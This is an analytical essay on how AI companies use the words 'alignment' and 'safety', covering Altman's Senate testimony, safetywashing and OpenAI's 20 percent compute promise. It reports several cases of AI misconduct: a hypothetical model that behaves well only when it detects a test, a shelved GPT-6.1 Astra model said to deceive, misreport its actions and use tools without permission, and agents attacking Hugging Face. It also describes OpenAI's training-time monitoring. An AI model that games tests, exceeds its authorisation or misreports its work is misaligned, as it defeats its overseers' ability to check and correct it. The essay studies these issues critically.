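Reports differ on the role of OpenAI's disbanded mission alignment team. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) says the team worked to keep AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values", and attributes this description to OpenAI. *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’* (Panda, 2026) calls it the second core safety unit that OpenAI had disbanded, after Superalignment. But according to Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist*, OpenAI called the team "a support function to help employees and the public understand our mission".

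OpenAI had an interest in making the loss sound small. Still, its account fits better with Altman's announcement in 2024, long before OpenAI had any bad news to soften, and with Platformer's description of a team created to promote the mission. A small team that keeps a company faithful to its purpose may well make it safer, but it is not a substitute for researchers who study whether a model will obey its developers. The team's closure is weak evidence about how much of that research OpenAI does.

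### Three awkward models

The four uses that concern AI behaviour often agree. They come apart in cases like these.

If a model helps a man empty his grandmother's savings account at his request, it may be perfectly aligned with him by Christiano's definition. It is misaligned with the company that made it if the company forbids fraud, so "aligned" means little here without specifying whom the model is aligned with. InstructGPT would often have complied with such a request. Ouyang and colleagues thought its willingness to follow harmful instructions was perhaps its greatest limitation. During training, they had told contractors to put helpfulness first.

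Suppose a novelist asks whether her dull manuscript is ready for publishers, and the model replies that it is brilliant. If raters enjoy praise, the reward model will learn to score it highly and the language model will learn to produce it. InstructGPT had a milder problem of the same kind. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was because the contractors had been instructed to reward humility about the limits of the model's knowledge.

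The last model behaves perfectly whenever it detects what appears to be a test, so every rater it recognises gives it full marks. Otherwise, it acts on its own preferences.

| Use of "alignment" | Helps the grandson | Flatters the novelist | Behaves well only in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent alignment | Aligned with him, not with a company that forbids fraud | Misaligned if it wants approval more than it wants to help her | Misaligned |
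| Instructions and preferences | Aligned, unless raters mark down harmful answers | Aligned, if raters like flattery | Appears aligned |
| Human values | Misaligned | Misaligned, by most people's values | Misaligned |
| Freedom from slant | Not relevant | Fails, because the praise is false | Passes any test it recognises |

Preference ratings do worst in the last two columns, and they are the easiest of the four to turn into a score. A developer can improve them by hiring experts who dislike flattery, or by disguising its tests, though it then has to know that the disguise worked.

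### Altman on alignment and capability

In the same 2023 interview, Altman said that people talk about alignment and capability as if they were independent, but "they're very close". He said that better alignment techniques lead to better capabilities, and vice versa. He gave training on human feedback as an example and suggested that it might not even be mainly an alignment technique, since it makes a system more usable.

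He qualified the remark by saying that alignment and capability differ in some cases, and that "they're important cases". He also said he did not think anyone had "discovered a way to align a super powerful system", and that training on human feedback worked at the current scale.

InstructGPT supports the part of Altman's remark about techniques. The alignment training of its largest version took less than 2 percent of the computing power that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3, and it helped customers more than making the model a hundred times bigger. Ouyang and colleagues worried about an "alignment tax", a loss of ability that would tempt companies to skip the training. They found one on some standard tests and removed most of it. The most hopeful reading of Altman's remark is that companies will align their models without being forced to if the benefits cover the expense.

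A more helpful model is not necessarily more aligned. Training that makes a model more helpful can also make it better at carrying out harmful requests. InstructGPT, for example, was more helpful than GPT-3 but also produced more toxic text when asked to.

The link also comes partly from how alignment is measured. If a company judges both alignment and its product by which answers people prefer, both scores will rise together whatever is happening inside the model. Altman said that GPT-4 was the "most capable and most aligned model" OpenAI had released. To learn anything from the claim about alignment, one would want a test that a capable but misaligned model could fail.

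Altman seems to want such a test himself. He told Fridman he cared that OpenAI's "degree of alignment increases faster than our rate of capability progress", and checking that requires measuring the two separately. But at TED in 2025 he said that safety and capability were becoming "one dimensional", which makes it harder to say what he would be comparing.

### Why the word drifted

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, has said he prefers "alignment" to "safety" as a name for his concern. He thinks "safety" makes people imagine a harmless but useless machine. But he added that "alignment" was "slowly sliding backwards on the semantic treadmill" and that he might soon need a new word.

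On this account, specialists choose a word for a hard problem, other people apply it to easier, related problems, and the specialists then need a new word. The later terms "intent alignment" and "superalignment" fit this pattern, since each restores a meaning that "alignment" alone no longer reliably conveyed. The adoption of "alignment" itself fits less well. Christiano had earlier called his subject "the control problem", and he changed the name because some people had concerns about that phrase, not because companies had applied it to easier problems.

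Specialists' meanings can be strange too, so the public would not always be better informed if it adopted their vocabulary. Soares, for example, counts an advanced AI as "safe" if releasing it carries no more than a 50 percent chance of killing over a billion people. He argues that anyone who could get the risk that low on a really useful system could probably get it much lower.

Kirk and colleagues doubt that "alignment" ever had a settled meaning. They compare it to what the political theorist Ernesto Laclau called an empty signifier, a word with no fixed meaning that different groups define in their own ways. They list many things researchers have wanted to align AI with, including people's standards, motives, intentions, goals, expectations, values, and stated, revealed or idealised preferences. Almost nobody objects to aligning powerful AI with human values, partly because the phrase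 doesn't commit anyone to anything.

Their account explains executives' speeches better than it explains the technical papers. Neither Christiano's definition nor a contractor's tick-box form is empty. Kirk and colleagues recognise that the word can't stay vague once a developer has to collect data, because the developer must then decide what to count and whose judgement to use. But when the company announces that "our model is more aligned", it leaves those decisions out. An executive can say this sincerely, and a listener can still hear a claim about superintelligence.

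### Alignment tests in 2026

By 2026, OpenAI was using "alignment" to mean something closer to Christiano's concern than to a contractor's preference. The alignment tests in its system card for GPT-6 Astra still test behaviour, but the testers look for signs, such as deception, that the model is working against the people it serves, which a pleasant answer does not rule out.

Such tests can now stop a release. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Jain said it also fell short in how it told users about the work it had done.

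The published details all come from the Wall Street Journal, which broke the story. The new model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes described its own actions inaccurately. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it could continue a task without asking the user's permission, and that it sometimes used outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe. Jain said it did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, but The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the Wall Street Journal did not identify them. The reports give no scores or pass marks, so outsiders can't judge how far short the model fell or whether an earlier one would have passed.

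The same model had improved at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished. Jain said it was difficult to get an agent to push through obstacles and also stay within its permitted scope. This looks like one of the important cases Altman mentioned in 2023. Customers want an agent that doesn't give up, but such an agent may treat a missing permission as another obstacle.

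It also shows how far Zuckerberg's and Amodei's meanings overlap. An agent that uses a tool without permission and then misreports what it did is a bad product, and its owner may well complain. Its behavior is also a small version of what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. But the owner can complain only if he finds out, and a misleading report makes that less likely.

OpenAI wrote that it did not believe the industry had "solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. It is very unlikely to have meant that chatbots still struggle to follow instructions. The company plans to keep the underlying model, look for the cause of the problem and apply further training that rewards the right behaviour. This is the same kind of training that InstructGPT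 received, and it has the same weakness. A model that has learned only to look as if it stays within its authority will earn the same reward as one that has learned to stay within it, unless the people giving the reward can tell them apart.

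## How talk of one kind of safety can reassure about another

When someone asks the head of an AI company about catastrophe and hears about a well-behaved product, the answer may be true and still not answer the question. Critics call this evasive, and the charge behind their complaint is one of substitution, which means answering a concern about one kind of safety with evidence about another. It goes further than saying that "safety" is a vague word, because it holds that companies benefit from the vagueness. As an argument, it runs like this:

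1. Somebody asks about catastrophe, such as people losing control of AI.
2. The speaker replies with evidence about a product, such as how often it refuses harmful requests.
3. Both people call the subject "safety", so the listener doesn't notice that it has changed.
4. The listener ends up more reassured than the evidence warrants.

The listener is misled only if all four steps happen in the same exchange. If nobody has asked about catastrophe, an executive who talks about refusals is only describing a product. If the listener notices the change of subject, the answer is evasive but doesn't mislead them. The executive doesn't have to intend this, and may not notice the change either.

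How much evidence should reassure a listener depends on how much more likely it is when things are going well than when they are going badly. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a company will be able to control its future systems. Suppose also that a company with this ability would report good refusal scores 95 percent of the time, and a company without it 85 percent of the time. Good scores should then raise the listener's confidence from 50 percent to about 53 percent. A listener whose confidence rises to 80 percent is far too reassured.

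### Altman and Blumenthal

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman testified before a U.S. Senate subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal. According to the official transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, he began by saying that GPT-4 was more likely to respond truthfully and "refuse harmful requests" than any other widely deployed model of similar capability. In the same sentence he said that government intervention would be "critical to mitigate the risks of increasingly powerful models", and he then suggested licensing and testing for models above some threshold of capability. His call for intervention suggests that he was not presenting GPT-4's refusals as an answer to catastrophic risk.

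During questioning, Blumenthal quoted Altman's old warning that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs", which was the senator's own biggest nightmare. He asked Altman what his biggest nightmare was and whether he shared the concern about jobs.

Altman answered only the part about jobs. He expected a significant effect that was hard to predict. He thought GPT-4 would "entirely automate away some jobs" and create better ones, and that reducing the harm would mostly be up to government. He also said people should think of GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature", and that they had a great deal of control over how they used it.

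It was the questioner who changed the subject. His reading was strained, since unemployment doesn't threaten humanity's continued existence. Altman accepted it, though he knew better than anyone in the room what he had meant. That is understandable, because correcting it would have meant contradicting the chairman and then explaining on live television how his industry might end the human race.

Altman's remark about tools comes closest to substituting one kind of safety for another. His old warning was about superhuman machines, and his reassurance about control was about GPT-4. But he offered that reassurance as a reason not to panic about jobs, and he didn't claim that people would have the same control over later systems.

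Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, noticed the gap. He told the senators that he didn't think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that "he never told us what his worst fear actually is". When Blumenthal let Altman respond, Altman said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which could happen in many ways, and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". He again didn't mention extinction or loss of control. He did name a specific fear a few minutes later, when he told Senator Josh Hawley that models' ability to manipulate and persuade people was among his "areas of greatest concern".

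Altman also submitted written testimony, so these answers weren't everything he told the committee. The exchange shows a question about extinction going unanswered twice, but it is a poor example of substitution. Altman talked about the labour market, not guardrails. Neither man used the word "safety", so the word can't have hidden anything, and a listener objected within minutes.

### Altman at TED, and two better answers

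Altman's TED interview in April 2025 is a closer match. When Chris Anderson asked about departures from OpenAI's safety team, Altman cited the company's safety record with its users. This time the speaker changed the subject, and the shared word "safety" made that easy, because a safety team and a safety record sound as if they concern the same thing. Anderson noticed, and his objection shows that he had been asking about future systems. People in the audience may have been easier to satisfy.

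Altman did address the question elsewhere in the interview. When Anderson raised his worry about a self-copying agent, Altman cited the Preparedness Framework, which at least covers dangers of that scale. In September 2026, a television interviewer asked Dario Amodei how likely AI was to kill people, and his answer, though arguably vague, also addressed the question.

| Exchange | What the questioner raised | What the executive talked about | Who changed the subject? |
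|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal and Altman, 2023 | A threat to humanity's existence, then jobs | Jobs | Blumenthal |
| Anderson and Altman, 2025 | Departures from the safety team | OpenAI's record with its users | Altman |
| Anderson and Altman, 2025 | An agent that copies itself | The Preparedness Framework | Nobody |
| Amodei's television interview, 2026 | The chance that AI will kill people | The chance that AI will kill people | Nobody |

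Four exchanges are too few to show how often executives substitute one kind of safety for another. But Altman both made this substitution and kept the two kinds separate in a single conversation, which rules out some simple explanations of how he talks about safety.

### When an answer about guardrails is relevant

An executive might reply that guardrails are part of the same subject, since a refusal to help with a pathogen is also meant to prevent mass harm. There may be less obvious connections too. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out in *What Is AI Safety?* that language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in their training data, so a technique that deals with one might well help with the other.

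Harding and Kirk-Giannini also point out that anyone who says work on present systems reduces catastrophic risk from future ones is assuming that the two are similar enough for the lessons to carry over. They think the plausibility of this assumption varies from case to case. They raise it to defend research on present systems, which they don't think should have to be justified by its effect on future ones.

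That seems fair to researchers, but an executive who has been asked about catastrophe should give the listener the extra premise, because without it his evidence doesn't bear on the question. Altman supplied one at TED when he argued that OpenAI learns to build safe systems by releasing them while the stakes are low. People can dispute that claim, but Anderson's audience could at least see what Altman was asking them to believe.

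Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology thinks refusal scores provide too little information even about present products. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), he responds to the International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts wrote. He comes from system safety, a branch of engineering that has dealt with dangerous software for decades. In that field, safety is a property of the whole system, including the model, the software around it, the people who use it and the organisation that runs it. He argues that much of the AI field mistakes a model's reliability for safety.

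A hospital might, for example, install a model that passes every refusal test, then give it access to prescriptions without telling anyone to check them. The hospital would be dangerous despite the model's excellent scores. Dobbe calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron, because nobody can design a whole system around a product that people might use for anything. If he is right, a chatbot company can offer very little reassurance about any kind of safety. Readers can reject that conclusion and still accept his point that a model's score doesn't measure the safety of the place where people use it.

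### What the companies publish

Readers are more likely to miss a shift from one kind of safety to another if companies routinely use the word for very different dangers. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026), a paper from the CHI conference on human-computer interaction, suggests that they do. It examines 75 public documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, three companies chosen for their chatbots' market share. The researchers searched each company's website for seven words (harm, responsibility, trust, safety, transparency, accountability and mitigation), took the top 25 results for each company, and excluded duplicates, marketing and anything written by outsiders. They finished collecting the documents by July 2025, and ended up with 38 updates, 28 opinion pieces, and 9 help or research pages.

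One researcher read a random subset of the documents and drafted a list of themes. Two researchers tested the list on more documents and revised it, and the first researcher then applied the final version to all 75 documents. They looked at what the companies discussed under the heading of safety and how the wording made the companies look.

The lists of risks ranged from toxic language and bias to biological weapons and systems that deceive their developers. An Anthropic document listed both "sycophancy and a stated desire for power", although sycophancy is mostly a product fault and a desire for power is a major worry about loss of control. Google illustrated the problem of badly specified goals with a robot barista that throws the coffee at the customer because that is the quickest way to deliver it. OpenAI wrote that more than a hundred million users "rely on the work of our safety teams",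 which makes safety sound like a service to users.

De and colleagues also distinguish responsibility, a duty to prevent harm, from accountability, an obligation to explain and justify harm that has already happened. The companies freely shared responsibility among themselves, their users, governments and civil society, but the documents rarely made clear who was accountable. Google advised governments to be cautious about changing liability law, arguing that the wrong rules might stifle innovation or "even reduce safety".

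Accountability matters when talk of one kind of safety reassures people about another, because it gives listeners a way to test what they hear. A company that will have to answer for a failure has a reason to be careful about what it promises. If nobody will have to answer for the failure, the company risks little by offering reassurance.

The study is limited evidence for the charge. De and colleagues deliberately counted trust and transparency as parts of safety, so their search was bound to find a wide range of concerns, though that doesn't explain why flattery and a desire for power appeared in the same phrase. They describe their reading as interpretive and say that it can't be generalised. They also studied official web pages, not speeches or interviews. Web pages can mix up different subjects, but they can't show how executives respond to questions.

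Their own complaint is also nearly the opposite of the charge. They thought the companies' comparisons with nuclear power and chemical or biological weapons made people dwell on hypothetical threats and left practical ways of reducing the danger mostly unaddressed.

Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, studied one company, OpenAI, over a longer period. They collected 424 articles from the news and research pages of its website, dating from December 2015 to July 2025, along with its research publications, and counted how often certain words appeared each year. These are some of the counts for the website.

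| Word | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe or safety | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| Risk | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| Alignment | 5 | 57 | 37 | 40 | 18 |
| Ethics | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

Only 16 of the 424 articles (3.8 percent) used any form of the word "ethics". The article that used it most announced a new chief compliance officer, whose previous job title at Uber included the word. OpenAI filed 52 research articles under "Ethics & Safety", but only seven of them mentioned ethics in the text.

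Counts of "safety" rose strikingly in 2023 and 2024, but they are totals, so they go up whenever OpenAI publishes more. They also combine different senses of a word. "Policy" peaked in 2017, when OpenAI mostly used it as a technical term for how an AI agent chooses actions, while most later uses were about governance. The meaning of "safety" may well have shifted in a similar way, which can't be seen from a keyword count.

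Wilfley and colleagues tried to get round this by using software to group phrases with similar meanings, then labelling the groups by hand. In OpenAI's research publications, policy and governance formed distinct groups, while reliability, high-stakes risk and content safety partly overlapped. On the website, reliability, governance, security and transparency all merged. The researchers concluded that when OpenAI addresses the public, it combines many different concerns under the single label of "AI safety". If so, OpenAI gives the least help in telling these concerns apart to the readers who need it most. I would not put much weight on the overlaps themselves, since any two-dimensional map of meanings can place phrases with different meanings close together.

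They also accuse OpenAI of ethics-washing, but the word counts can't establish that. A company can treat people fairly without using the word "ethics", and it can call that work "safety" instead.

### Do listeners take too much comfort?

Neither group of researchers measured how readers interpreted the documents. De and colleagues suggest that surveys or controlled experiments could be used to find out. In a simple experiment, a researcher could show people a question about loss of control, followed by one of three replies. The first would give a model's refusal scores and call them "safety results", the second would call the same scores "results for our content rules", and the third would give no scores. Everyone would then estimate the chance of losing control of AI.

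If people who read about "safety results" were calmer than people who read about "content rules", the word "safety" would be misleading them. If both groups were equally calm, and calmer than people who saw no scores, the problem would be that any good news reassures people, which clearer vocabulary wouldn't fix.

The indirect evidence is mixed. ISO and IEC's advice to avoid the word "safe" suggests that people do read too much into it. News reports gave the public different accounts of the same Senate testimony. Capelouto (2023), reporting for Semafor the same day, led with Altman's prediction about automated jobs, and CNN (2023) quoted his reply to Blumenthal as a remark about employment. But Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman discusses his 'greatest fears' for AI* drew on the answer that Marcus had pressed him to give.

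The senators don't seem to have taken much comfort from GPT-4's refusals. Dick Durbin repeated Altman's phrase about things going "quite wrong" and doubted that Congress could respond quickly or expertly enough. Blumenthal sounded happier, thanking Altman after his vague second answer and hoping the rest of the industry would follow his example. If anything reassured Blumenthal, it was probably Altman's willingness to admit to danger in general terms. That technique is different from substitution and possibly more effective.

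### Safetywashing

Critics use the broader term "safetywashing" for misleading people about safety. Scholl (2022) proposed it in *Safetywashing*, by analogy with greenwashing, in which companies make themselves look kinder to the environment than they are. His example of greenwashing was the oil company Chevron, which reportedly spent little on a two-acre butterfly preserve in California and many millions on television advertisements about it. As AI alignment attracted more money and attention, he expected more people to present their projects as "more alignment-friendly than they are". He thought a new company was already doing this when it described training AI to operate other software as the "safest path to general intelligence".

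Scholl may not have coined the word, since a reader replied that people in AI ethics were using it in 2018. By 2023, critics were also applying it to companies that say "safety" when they mean an AI that isn't biased or hateful, or that publicise a safety team without giving it much power.

Safetywashing and substitution overlap, but either can happen without the other. A company can safetywash in an advertisement, where no one has asked a question, and an honest executive can accidentally substitute one kind of safety for another in an interview.

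The comparison with greenwashing is imperfect because a company's carbon emissions can be measured, while researchers disagree about what would make AI safe. Critics may therefore be tempted to accuse people of safetywashing just for having different priorities. A researcher who thinks extinction is very unlikely, and who works to stop chatbots from giving bad medical advice, is doing safety work by her own standards and by most people's.

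One of Scholl's readers also doubted that such claims fool many people. He had trouble imagining a smart person believing the company's argument, and thought safetywashing works mainly on people who aren't paying attention or have a reason to believe it. Those groups would still include a lot of voters and some politicians.

Another reader, the researcher Dan Hendrycks, described a remedy his group had started using, which was to add a questionnaire to its papers in which the authors explain how their work reduces the risk of human extinction. This puts the missing premise in writing, where others can challenge it. A third reader expected researchers to treat the form as a formality, and worried that it would encourage people with nothing to say about safety to write something anyway.

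Much of the loose talk about safety is probably not meant to mislead. A large company has many teams and a press office that writes for everyone at once, and the meaning of "safety" had already broadened before most of its staff arrived. Scholl grants that some of the hotels that ask guests to reuse their towels do care about the environment, and he guesses that the signs do a little good. Specific commitments that later changed, such as OpenAI's promise of computing power for research on superintelligence, are better evidence of a company's intentions than how broadly it uses a word.

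### The reverse charge

Executives also face the opposite accusation, that they talk about future catastrophe to distract people from present harm. De and colleagues cite several critics who say such talk draws attention away from misinformation, inequality and environmental damage. Wilfley and colleagues write that OpenAI's executives stress catastrophic risk and deflect attention from concerns such as lost jobs. Part of their evidence is a 2023 hearing of Blumenthal's subcommittee. If they mean the one on May 16, it was a strange choice, because in the U.S. Senate transcript Altman discusses jobs at length and declines two invitations to describe a catastrophe.

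Heidy Khlaaf has accused Anthropic of a "veneer of safety". In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI companies and some safety organisations use a supposed arms race with China, and speculation about existential risk, to justify adopting military AI quickly and with lower safety standards.

Khlaaf and Myers West take their model of how to judge a technology's safety from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped to found the study of risk. Starr held that experts should estimate how dangerous a technology is, and that the public, through its institutions, should decide how much danger to accept. He thought a society in which the experts did both was autocratic. Khlaaf and Myers West say AI technologists now do both. They also say the technologists have taken terms from safety engineering, including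 "safety case" and "red-teaming", and given them weaker meanings. They call this "safety revisionism".

In one document that De and colleagues studied, Anthropic compares the testing of AI models with radiation monitoring at nuclear power stations and flight tests for new aircraft. The comparison is reasonable as an argument that AI needs such tests. But it could reassure readers more than the evidence warrants if they conclude that AI already has such tests, backed by outside regulators and decades of accident data.

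The charge of substitution and the reverse charge can both be true, since executives talk to many audiences. Readers can check either charge by looking at what the executive was asked. An executive who answers a question about a teenager's suicide by talking about superintelligence has changed the subject just as much as one who answers a question about extinction by citing refusal rates. Both charges are harder to accept when they are made against the same statement, and critics who make both sometimes seem to object to whichever danger the executive mentions.

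### Whether "safety" should mean less

If using one word for different risks causes the confusion, a separate term for catastrophic risk could help. The researcher Andrew Critch, replying to Scholl, wanted people to say "existential safety" more often. Harding and Kirk-Giannini instead argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that the field should include all research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, so that funders and politicians judge each project by how much harm it might prevent. Work on preventing extinction would still come first if it turned out to prevent the most harm, though they suspect it wouldn't.

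They also warn that a narrow meaning allows a different kind of safetywashing. A company that reserves "safety" for catastrophes from future systems can talk constantly about safety while resisting effective regulation. A company can misuse either meaning, so there is good reason not to expect too much from changing the definition.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue persuasively that filtering hate speech and studying loss of control can both be safety work. But success at one may be only weak evidence about the other, so someone who asks about loss of control needs more than good news about hate speech filters.

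The simplest precaution is for the questioner to name the harm, as Anthony Aguirre recommended during the dispute over image generators. This doesn't always work. Blumenthal read out an explicit warning about the continued existence of humanity, but within two sentences he was talking about jobs.

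## The promise of 20 percent of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a share of its computing power to research on controlling machines smarter than people. By August 2024 Sam Altman was describing that share as being for safety work across the company. Because OpenAI made the original promise in writing, anyone can compare later versions with it without having to guess what a speaker meant in an interview.

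### What OpenAI promised in 2023

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, made the promise on July 5 in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). They were starting the Superalignment team to find ways of steering AI systems much smarter than people, and they wanted to solve the core technical problems within four years. OpenAI would give this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over those four years. "Compute" means computing power, mostly time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models.

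The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, then use vast amounts of compute to multiply its work. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to check that its methods caught the worst kinds of misalignment. Sutskever and Leike wanted to go beyond the training on human feedback that helped make ChatGPT polite and useful. They didn't expect that training to be enough, because people can't reliably supervise a system much smarter than they are.

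Sutskever and Leike called the new team OpenAI's "chief basic research bet", but they expected "many teams to contribute". They said the new team's work was "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current models and on misuse, bias, disinformation and overreliance.

People shortened the promise almost at once. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes a post in which Leike himself wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount". He left out "secured to date", a phrase that matters a great deal at a company growing as fast as OpenAI.

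### The end of the team

Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other work. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it never got close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team received an ordinary allocation, which the company reviewed every quarter. When the team asked for more chips between reviews, executives routinely said no.

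One of the sources said nobody had explained how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent in each, or 1 or 2 percent in each of the first three and the rest in the fourth.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his requests for comment. The sources also disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board, including Sutskever, briefly removed Altman as chief executive, while one said the team had been short from the start. But Leike supported the main claim under his own name, writing that "sometimes we were struggling for compute".

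This is fairly good evidence about what one team received, but much weaker evidence about whether OpenAI broke its promise, because other teams may have worked on the same problem and more than three of the four years remained. The team's own plan gives some reason to save compute for later, since the team would need the most after building an automated researcher. But that doesn't explain why executives turned down requests from people who already had experiments to run.

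According to Holmes's *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, OpenAI said it was moving the researchers into its wider research arm. Despite his headline, Holmes thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. Researchers who work beside the people building the next model may have more influence on it, but they are also easier to reassign to product work.

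The company's priorities seem to have shifted along with its organisation. Altman and Greg Brockman answered Leike by calling for "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing" and harmony between safety and capabilities. Kahn took this to mean much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theories about making later, more powerful ones safe. OpenAI wrote in a statement on the day of that month's AI Seoul Summit that its safety work "has always happened across OpenAI".

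### How the wording changed

On July 22, 2024, five U.S. senators, including Brian Schatz of Hawaii, sent Altman twelve questions. The first was whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to "research on AI safety". If so, they wanted to know what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage it was devoting to that research.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on July 31. He wrote that the commitment "was always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company", rather than to one team, and that OpenAI continued to uphold it. He gave no amounts. The senators had asked about the percentage only in case he said no, and he had in effect said yes, so he didn't have to answer that question.

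Altman restated the promise in a post on August 1, which NDTV (2024) reprinted. He introduced it with the words "as we said last july".

| Version | Share of what? | For what purpose? | For whom? | Over what period? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 5, 2023 | "the compute we've secured to date" | "superintelligence alignment" | Mainly the new team, with "many teams" contributing | Four years |
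| Senators, July 22, 2024 | "its computing resources" | "research on AI safety" | Not stated | Not stated |
| Kwon, July 31, 2024 | "computing resources we had secured" | "AI safety" | Efforts "across our company" | "a multi-year period" |
| Altman, August 1, 2024 | "the computing resources" | "safety efforts" | "the entire company" | Not stated |

Kwon had a good case about who would receive the compute. OpenAI never promised all of it to the Superalignment team, and it said in 2023 that other teams would contribute. Many people who followed the company understandably assumed the team would get all of it, since OpenAI announced the team and the compute in the same sentence.

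His argument about what the compute was for was weak. In 2023 OpenAI promised the compute for aligning superintelligence and listed the safety of current models as separate, existing work. If the 20 percent had always covered safety in general, OpenAI could have counted the chips that already ran ChatGPT's filters towards it, and Sutskever and Leike would have had little to announce. Even if "many teams" could use the compute, it was still promised for aligning superintelligence.

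Kwon was more careful than almost everyone else about what the 20 percent was a share of, because he kept the words "we had secured". NDTV omitted them when it reported that OpenAI would allocate "20% of its computing resources" to safety-related research. Altman's phrase, "the computing resources", could refer to everything OpenAI had or to the compute it had secured by mid-2023. Kwon and Altman both said "at least", which allows OpenAI to allocate more than 20 percent but doesn't oblige it to.

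The exchange is close to substitution, but the senators changed the wording first. They asked about "AI safety", and Kwon answered in the same terms. Both sides had the original wording available, since the senators had cited the 2023 announcement in a footnote. Kwon's use of the word "always" counts against him. He could have written that OpenAI now applied the commitment to all its safety work, and the senators could then have asked why the commitment had changed.

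### What each reading would be worth

The amount of computing power promised depends heavily on what the 20 percent is a share of. To use invented numbers, suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing capacity in the first year, 300 in the second, 900 in the third and 2,700 in the fourth, or 4,000 in all, and that "secured to date" meant the first 100 units.

| Reading of "20 percent" | Total over four years | Share of all capacity |
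|---|---|---|
| 5 units a year | 20 units | 0.5 percent |
| 20 units a year | 80 units | 2 percent |
| 20 percent of each year's capacity | 800 units | 20 percent |

The largest total is forty times the smallest, although a spokesperson could describe any of them as 20 percent.

The growth in this example is realistic. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Friar (2026), gives the company's capacity as 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Twenty percent of the 2023 figure is 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2 percent of the 2025 figure. Computing power grew even faster than electrical capacity, since newer chips do more with the same power. Allowing for this, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew around fourfold a year. At that rate, the 80 units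 in the invented example would be just under 1 percent of the total.

"Secured" may cover more than the chips OpenAI was using in July 2023. Friar writes that companies have to commit to computing capacity years in advance, so OpenAI may already have signed contracts for machines that it would receive in 2024 or 2025. If those machines count, the promise was for more than 80 units, perhaps many more, but outsiders can't tell how many without seeing the contracts.

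A company-wide promise could also be more generous. If Altman meant 20 percent of everything OpenAI has, he was offering 800 units, compared with 80 in the 2023 announcement. Even if only a quarter of that went to aligning superintelligence, that would be 200 units, more than twice the original amount. This is the best defence of the new wording, but Altman didn't claim to be raising the promise and presented it as what OpenAI had said the year before.

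The wider purpose would also let OpenAI use either amount, the 80 units or the 800, entirely for content filters. A filter has to read the messages it screens, so it needs more compute as the number of users grows, and a popular chatbot could legitimately use a great deal of compute on filtering. The filters might protect many people from hate speech or sexual content, but they would do very little to solve the problem that Sutskever and Leike described. Sutskever later made the same distinction when he separated "trust and safety" from the kind of safety he meant.

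### Later figures

No 2025 or 2026 accounting of the promise is known, though OpenAI may have published one that is hard to find. It has published other figures that readers could mistake for such an accounting.

In August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI expanded its monitoring of models during training and testing. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which can alert staff. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the monitoring uses computing power equal to "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model rather than training it.

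This 20 percent is a share of a different total, the compute used by the work being monitored. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that OpenAI did not say how much of its compute it monitors. If the monitored work used a tenth of the company's compute, for example, monitoring would use 2 percent of the company's total, and if it used half, monitoring would use 10 percent.

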